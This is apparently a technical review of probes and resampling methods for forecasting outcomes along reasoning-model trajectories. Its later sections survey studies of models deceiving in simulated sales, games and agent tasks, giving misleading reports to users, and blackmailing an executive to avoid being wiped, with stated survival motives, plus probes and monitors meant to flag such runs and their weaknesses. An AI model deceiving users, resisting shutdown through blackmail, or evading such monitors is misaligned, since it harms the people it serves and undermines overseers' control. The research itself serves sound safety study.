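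The network's errors grew at later steps. *VinePPO* suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. Estimates from sampled continuations had smaller errors at later steps because outcomes become more settled towards the end. A probe therefore compares best with sampling early in a trajectory, where continuations are also longest and take the most compute.

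Probes can rank new questions by their resampled outcome probabilities, often better than simple text baselines. None of these studies shows that a probe can track how the outcome probability changes within a trajectory on a new question. One study found a small but consistent signal for jumps in this probability. Another found no reliable signal, but its labels were noisy and it read activations at the wrong positions.

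### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would score a probe, a text reader and a small number of continuations on the same prefixes, taken from trajectories on new questions. It should use questions that the model answers differently across runs, with several trajectories per question, sampled normally rather than decoded greedily. The continuations should use the same temperature and total length limit as the trajectories.

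The probe must read the hidden state at the last token of the prefix from which the continuations start. This matters at a fork, where the choice of token changes the likely outcome. As Zur and colleagues describe their method, the distribution at token t averages over the alternatives to that token, while the hidden state at t already includes the token the model wrote. If the model wrote "loss", an ideal probe would forecast a loss, but its training target would still include the runs in which the model wrote something else.

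Simple baselines should include the question's average outcome probability and the current position. The text reader should be a capable model trained on the same trajectories and labels as the probe, because the untrained readers in Levy and colleagues' study performed much worse than a trained one. The comparison should also include forced answers, which take little compute. Away from large forks, the resampling forecast should use Bigelow and colleagues' smoothing method.

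Levels and changes need separate scores. For levels, researchers can use the squared gap between the forecast and the resampled estimate, both overall and within questions, after correcting for sampling noise. For changes, they can compare the difference between two forecasts with the difference between the two resampled estimates, as *TPPO* (2026) does for a value network. They should use half of the continuations to find the forks and the other half to measure them. Otherwise, they will select positions where chance made the change look large, and every forecaster will seem to underestimate the change.

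The two scores require very different amounts of compute. With the noise correction, ten continuations per prefix are enough to score levels, because the errors average out over thousands of prefixes. Measuring a single fork takes about 200 per prefix, which keeps the standard error of a change between two positions to at most five percentage points. The table assumes trajectories of 4,208 tokens, the average in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, and continuations that are on average half as long.

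| Measurement | Trajectories | Prefixes per trajectory | Continuations per prefix | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 400 | 20 | 10 | 0.17 billion |
| Changes | 100 | 40 | 200 | 1.68 billion |

The second row would use 20 prefixes spread over the trajectory and another 20 about ten tokens apart in the stretch where the curve changes most. The total of 1.85 billion tokens is close to the 1.77 billion that Bigelow and colleagues generated for *Forking Fast*. Generating them would cost roughly $3,700 at the price in their original GPT-3.5 study, about $2 per million tokens. Training the probe would add only about 84 million tokens, from four runs on each of 5,000 questions, because the probe can learn from one ending per trajectory.

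## Deceptive and harmful outcomes

Most of the evidence so far comes from exam answers, mathematics and tool calls. An overseer would care more about runs that end in a lie or a harmful action, and would want to know when such a run became likely to end that way. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, found sharp turns towards deception in many trajectories, whereas *Thought Branches* found that a misleading hint takes effect gradually. The two papers studied different tasks, and neither ran both methods on the same trajectories, so it is too early to say whether the methods give conflicting results.

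### Five settings that reward deception

Merrill and Srivastava built five simulated settings in which a model can gain by misleading someone. In a card game, it can lie about the cards it plays face down. As a maze guide paid per instruction, it can send an explorer by a longer route. It can also recommend a bad investment that pays a high commission, hide a fault in a used car, or invent a better job offer to raise its salary. The simulation records the true state, so a program can label each outcome without human judgement. In the maze, however, any move off the shortest path is labelled deceptive, even if the model made a mistake. The guide's prompt also gives it the goal of keeping the explorer in the maze longer, which comes close to asking for deception.

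They ran each situation several times and, if the model was honest in some runs and deceptive in others, kept one trajectory of each kind. This gave them 100,000 trajectories from four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They then sampled 50 continuations from each of about 1.46 million prefixes. This came to 91.5 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as *Forking Fast* used.

Even so, they measured only 14 or 15 prefixes per trajectory, while the average trajectory had 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model. They first used a binary search to look for the earliest prefix from which more than half of the continuations are deceptive. They then added eight points one at a time, each in the middle of the gap between measured prefixes where the share of deceptive continuations rose most. This method finds one large jump with few measurements but leaves the rest of the curve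 sparsely measured, so it could miss a second jump and provides little information about slow changes.

Merrill and Srivastava defined a turning point towards deception as a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the deception rate from one sentence to the next. They found turning points in 16% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive trajectories and in 26%, 41% and 58% of those from the other three models. The first turning point came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. Equally sharp falls occurred in 21% to 71% of the honest trajectories. These shares vary even more between settings than between models.

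| Model and setting | Deceptive trajectories with a sharp rise | Honest trajectories with a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B, maze | 82% | 2% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B, car sales | 42% | 42% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B, job offer | 2% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, investment advice | 2% | 79% |

The starting rate probably explains much of this pattern. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same prompt, and so at the same deception rate. If that rate is 0.9, the honest trajectory has to fall by 90 points, while the deceptive one has to rise by only 10. The deceptive one can't rise by more than 30 points in one step unless it first falls below 0.7. The models in the last two rows may therefore deceive most of the time in those settings. If so, the prompt may have nearly determined the outcome, and the lack of sharp rises doesn't mean that the models drifted towards deception gradually.

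The model can also still be honest after a turning point. A rise in the share of deceptive continuations from 0.2 to 0.55 counts as a turning point, although 45% of the continuations from there are honest.

### How the 0.3 threshold behaves

Each estimate from 50 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.07, so the difference between two estimates has a standard error of up to 0.10, a third of the 30-point threshold. If the true rate stays at 0.5, sampling error alone produces a rise of more than 30 points in about one comparison in 1,100. Over 14 comparisons, this would create a false turning point in about 1% of trajectories, and probably somewhat more because the search returns to places where chance made the rise look large. These false turning points are a minor problem where 40% of trajectories have a turning point, but they could matter where only around 2% do.

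Errors are more common close to the threshold. A true rise from 0.4 to 0.6 would pass as a turning point about 13% of the time, and a true rise from 0.3 to 0.7 would be missed about 16% of the time. Small changes also greatly outnumber large ones, and roughly two thirds of the measured changes above 10 points were below 20. Some of the recorded turning points must therefore be smaller rises that looked larger by chance.

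Merrill and Srivastava checked their sample size by drawing 100 continuations per prefix for 100 trajectories and comparing random subsets with the full set. Estimates from 50 continuations differed from those from all 100 by an average of 0.033. The average error relative to the true rate should be √2 times as large, or about 0.047, because the 50 continuations were among the 100.

### Recognising a turning point

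They also trained classifiers to recognise turning points towards deception from the prefix up to and including the turning sentence. They trained each classifier on four settings and tested it on the fifth.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Words and word pairs in the text | 0.47–0.54 |
| Last-layer hidden state at the latest token | 0.65–0.71 |
| Attention patterns | 0.64–0.73 |
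| Attention patterns and a compressed hidden state | 0.70–0.76 |

The attention patterns record how strongly the latest token draws on the current sentence compared with earlier ones, and how this changes between sentences.

Word counts are a weak text baseline. They transfer poorly because each setting has its own vocabulary, such as "commission" in the investment setting and "conceal" in the car sales setting. Human readers did much better. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowdworkers extracts from trajectories that ended in deception. By majority vote, the workers predicted deception for 26% of the extracts that stopped just before the turning sentence and 79% of those that included it. The model often states its choice in the turning sentence, as in this example from the card game: "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is...". A language model trained to read the text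 might therefore match the classifiers that use activations.

The classifiers flag a change only after the model has written the sentence that caused it. They don't estimate the deception rate before or after that sentence, so their scores don't show whether a probe could track how that rate changes.

To test for causes, Merrill and Srivastava changed the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. At the turning sentence, they replaced these outputs with those from an honest continuation of the same prefix. They chose the heads using the card game, where changing fewer than 10% of a model's heads lowered the deceptive sentence's typical probability per token by 46% to 75%. In the other settings, this probability fell by 31% to 77%. Replacing the outputs of random heads had a much smaller effect.

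A model that becomes less likely to write one exact sentence may still write a different lie. Merrill and Srivastava therefore also steered the same heads in the 7-billion-parameter model for 50 tokens and resampled the outcomes. The average deception rate fell from 63% to 52%, so the heads have at least a modest influence on the outcome.

### Stated motives for blackmail

*Thought Branches* uses resampling to find out which sentences lead a model to blackmail. In the scenario, the model handles a company's email, which reveals that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the study took 20 trajectories that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence.

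Some of these trajectories contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival." If such a statement drove the blackmail, removing it should make blackmail less likely. The model can restate a removed idea later in other words, so the study resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. Self-preservation statements took about one to four rounds to eliminate, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points for a blackmail rate near 50%. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had larger effects.

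These results are stronger evidence about the effect of statements about survival than about the effect of a survival motive. Every continuation still includes the prompt, which announces the wipe and tells the model to analyse how the situation affects its ability to pursue its goals. A motive could act through the hidden states without appearing in the text, and the study acknowledges that its method can't exclude this. But a monitor that flagged every statement about survival would be flagging sentences that barely change the outcome probability.

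The study also inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but those the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues inserted a false claim of error, the model nearly always recovered, perhaps partly because it would rarely have written that sentence itself.

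### Influence that builds up gradually

The same study gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The study selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, it chose one trajectory that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It then copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

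According to the slides for *Thought Branches*, the share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single pivot point. The hint seems to bias many small choices, such as whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often signals reconsideration, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning.

All of these trajectories ended in the hinted answer, so the curves had to rise eventually, and only their gradual shape is informative. They also differ from the outcome curves of the original runs, because the model no longer sees the hint when it writes the continuations. With the hint present, the hinted answer might have been likely from the first sentence.

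Gradual influence is hard to measure in a single trajectory because the sampling error from 100 continuations would hide a shift of two percentage points. For hiring decisions, the study therefore had Qwen3-8B assess each version of a CV 500 times and drew only one continuation from each sentence. It then grouped similar sentences from different trajectories and averaged their effects. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, made the model more likely to reject them.

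### Forecasting harmful responses

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models potentially malicious requests and trained probes to predict from the prompt and reasoning whether the final response would be harmful. A separate classifier judged whether each response was harmful. Reading the probe at every token shows how the forecast changes along the trajectory.

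Pooling helped greatly, as it did for exam answers. The average AUROC was 0.93 when the probe used the highest value of each feature so far and 0.72 when it used only the latest token. The single-token forecast moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The martingale property limits how much an outcome probability can move, on average, over a whole trajectory, and four moves of this size exceed that limit, so most of the movement must come from the probe. The pooled curve is smoother, but that is no evidence that it follows the outcome probability, because pooling would smooth almost any signal.

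Language models that read the written reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.88. As in the study by Levy and colleagues, these models had no training on the task, so the comparison favours the probe. In 3% to 12% of cases, the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. The probe caught about 40% of these cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of negative cases.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on summaries of the probe's curve, such as its trend and final level. It raised AUROC by an average of 21.7 points in the 34 of 112 comparisons where the original probe scored below 0.70. Some of those probes ranked cases worse than chance. One scored 0.31 on a new dataset, where reversing its ranking would have given 0.69.

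Forecasts of harm improved steadily as the models wrote more, while forecasts of mathematical errors were almost at their best after 5% of the reasoning. The mathematics result fits Bulut's evidence that such probes mostly detect hard problems. For harm, the outcome may remain undecided for longer, or the probe may need more text to detect it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues labelled single responses and did not resample, so their results can't separate these explanations.

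### Why deceptive answers flip more often

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) argue that deception is an unstable state. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work, and asked which option to choose. This measures whether a model recommends deception, which may differ from how it would act.

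For each dilemma, Yuan and colleagues sampled five trajectories at temperature 1 and counted how often the other four recommendations differed from the first. Deceptive recommendations flipped much more often than honest ones. Rephrasing the dilemma or adding noise to the activations produced the same pattern. They conclude that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of the model's internal space.

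But resampling would produce this asymmetry whenever deception is rarer than honesty. Let q be the probability of a deceptive recommendation on one dilemma. The chance of a deceptive run followed by an honest one is q(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse order is the same. Averaging over dilemmas and dividing by how often each kind of first run occurs gives

flip rate of deceptive answers / flip rate of honest answers = (1 − q̄)/q̄

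where q̄ is the average of q. If 20% of recommendations are deceptive, they will flip four times as often as honest ones, whatever the model's internal geometry. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and reasoning made them more honest. The geometric account therefore has to rest on the other experiments, such as those that add noise or compare hidden states directly.

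The size of the flip rate is more informative. If a fifth of the dilemmas always led to deception and the rest never did, no answer would flip. If every dilemma had a 20% chance of deception, 80% of deceptive answers would flip. Yuan and colleagues report that a large proportion flipped, so many deceptive answers came from dilemmas on which the model often recommends honesty.

Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash predict the model's recommendations from reasoning that stopped just before the model revealed its choice. Gemini was right in about 97% of honest cases and 53% of deceptive ones. The 53% is above chance, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as chance, because a predictor that ignored the text and answered "honest" 97% of the time would be right in only 3% of deceptive cases. The sample was balanced, so when Gemini predicted deception, it must have been right about 95%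 of the time. Some of its misses may have been unavoidable, because the outcome may not yet have been determined where the reasoning stopped.

Yuan and colleagues forced models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Stretches of honest answers lasted longer than stretches of deceptive ones, and the forced answer often stopped changing well before the reasoning ended. They did not resample continuations from those sentences, so the outcome may not have become fixed at the same point as the forced answer.

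### Matching the probe to the curve

A model's response can end in deception because an unlikely outcome happened to occur, or because the response shifted toward deception gradually or suddenly. Each of these three cases needs a different label and test.

| Deception rate along the trajectory | Label for training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low, for example at 3%, until the model acts | The rate at the prompt, from hundreds of runs | Compare forecasts with measured rates across prompts |
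| Climbs slowly, for example by 2 points per sentence | The rates at widely spaced prefixes | Compare changes over ten or more sentences |
| Jumps at one sentence | The rates just before and just after it | Compare the jump's size and position, using fresh continuations |

If every run has a steady 3% chance of ending in deception, even a perfect probe would give them all the same forecast. That forecast could help in deciding whether to deploy the model, but not which runs to stop early. Rates this low are easy to miss, since a sample of 50 continuations would contain no deceptive ending 22% of the time. *Thought Branches* and Merrill and Srivastava both used top-p sampling, which may remove some rare routes to deception.

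A single run of a task can't show how often a model would deceive users on that task. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as conflicting orders or broken tools. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate could mean that it misleads users every time on a quarter of the tasks, or a quarter of the time on every task. They also reran 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive, but showed the model a notice that put pressure on it two turns later than before. Only 12 of the 23 runs with a clear verdict were deceptive. The delay may have reduced deception, but rerunning the tasks unchanged might have produced a similar drop.

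The *AgentDecept* probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on finished runs. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 19% of the runs with false claims. Runs averaged 16 turns, so even this threshold could raise a false alarm in as many as 16% of honest runs. The transcripts came from Gemini, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe's score therefore reflects information in the text and isn't evidence about Gemini's own hidden states.

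Labels based on turning points miss gradual drift. If an outcome's probability rose from 10% to 90% in 40 steps of two points each, no step would be labeled positive, even though the likely outcome reverses. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes a test for gradual change. It trains a detector on hidden states from the steps before an agent's deceptive decision, then applies it unchanged to the average of the hidden states from all steps since the start. A rising score would still be ambiguous, because the average may just be growing more similar to the detector's training data.

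None of these studies scored a probe's forecasts against a curve of resampled deception rates. Merrill and Srivastava's data would allow a first attempt without generating more text, because they include measured deception rates for 1.46 million prefixes. The probe should learn from those rates rather than from how each trajectory ended, because the data contain one honest and one deceptive trajectory for each situation. A probe trained on the endings would learn to forecast 0.5 at every prompt, even where the model deceives only 5% of the time. Testing the probe on gradual changes in the deception rate would require additional prefixes, because the existing ones cluster around the largest jump.
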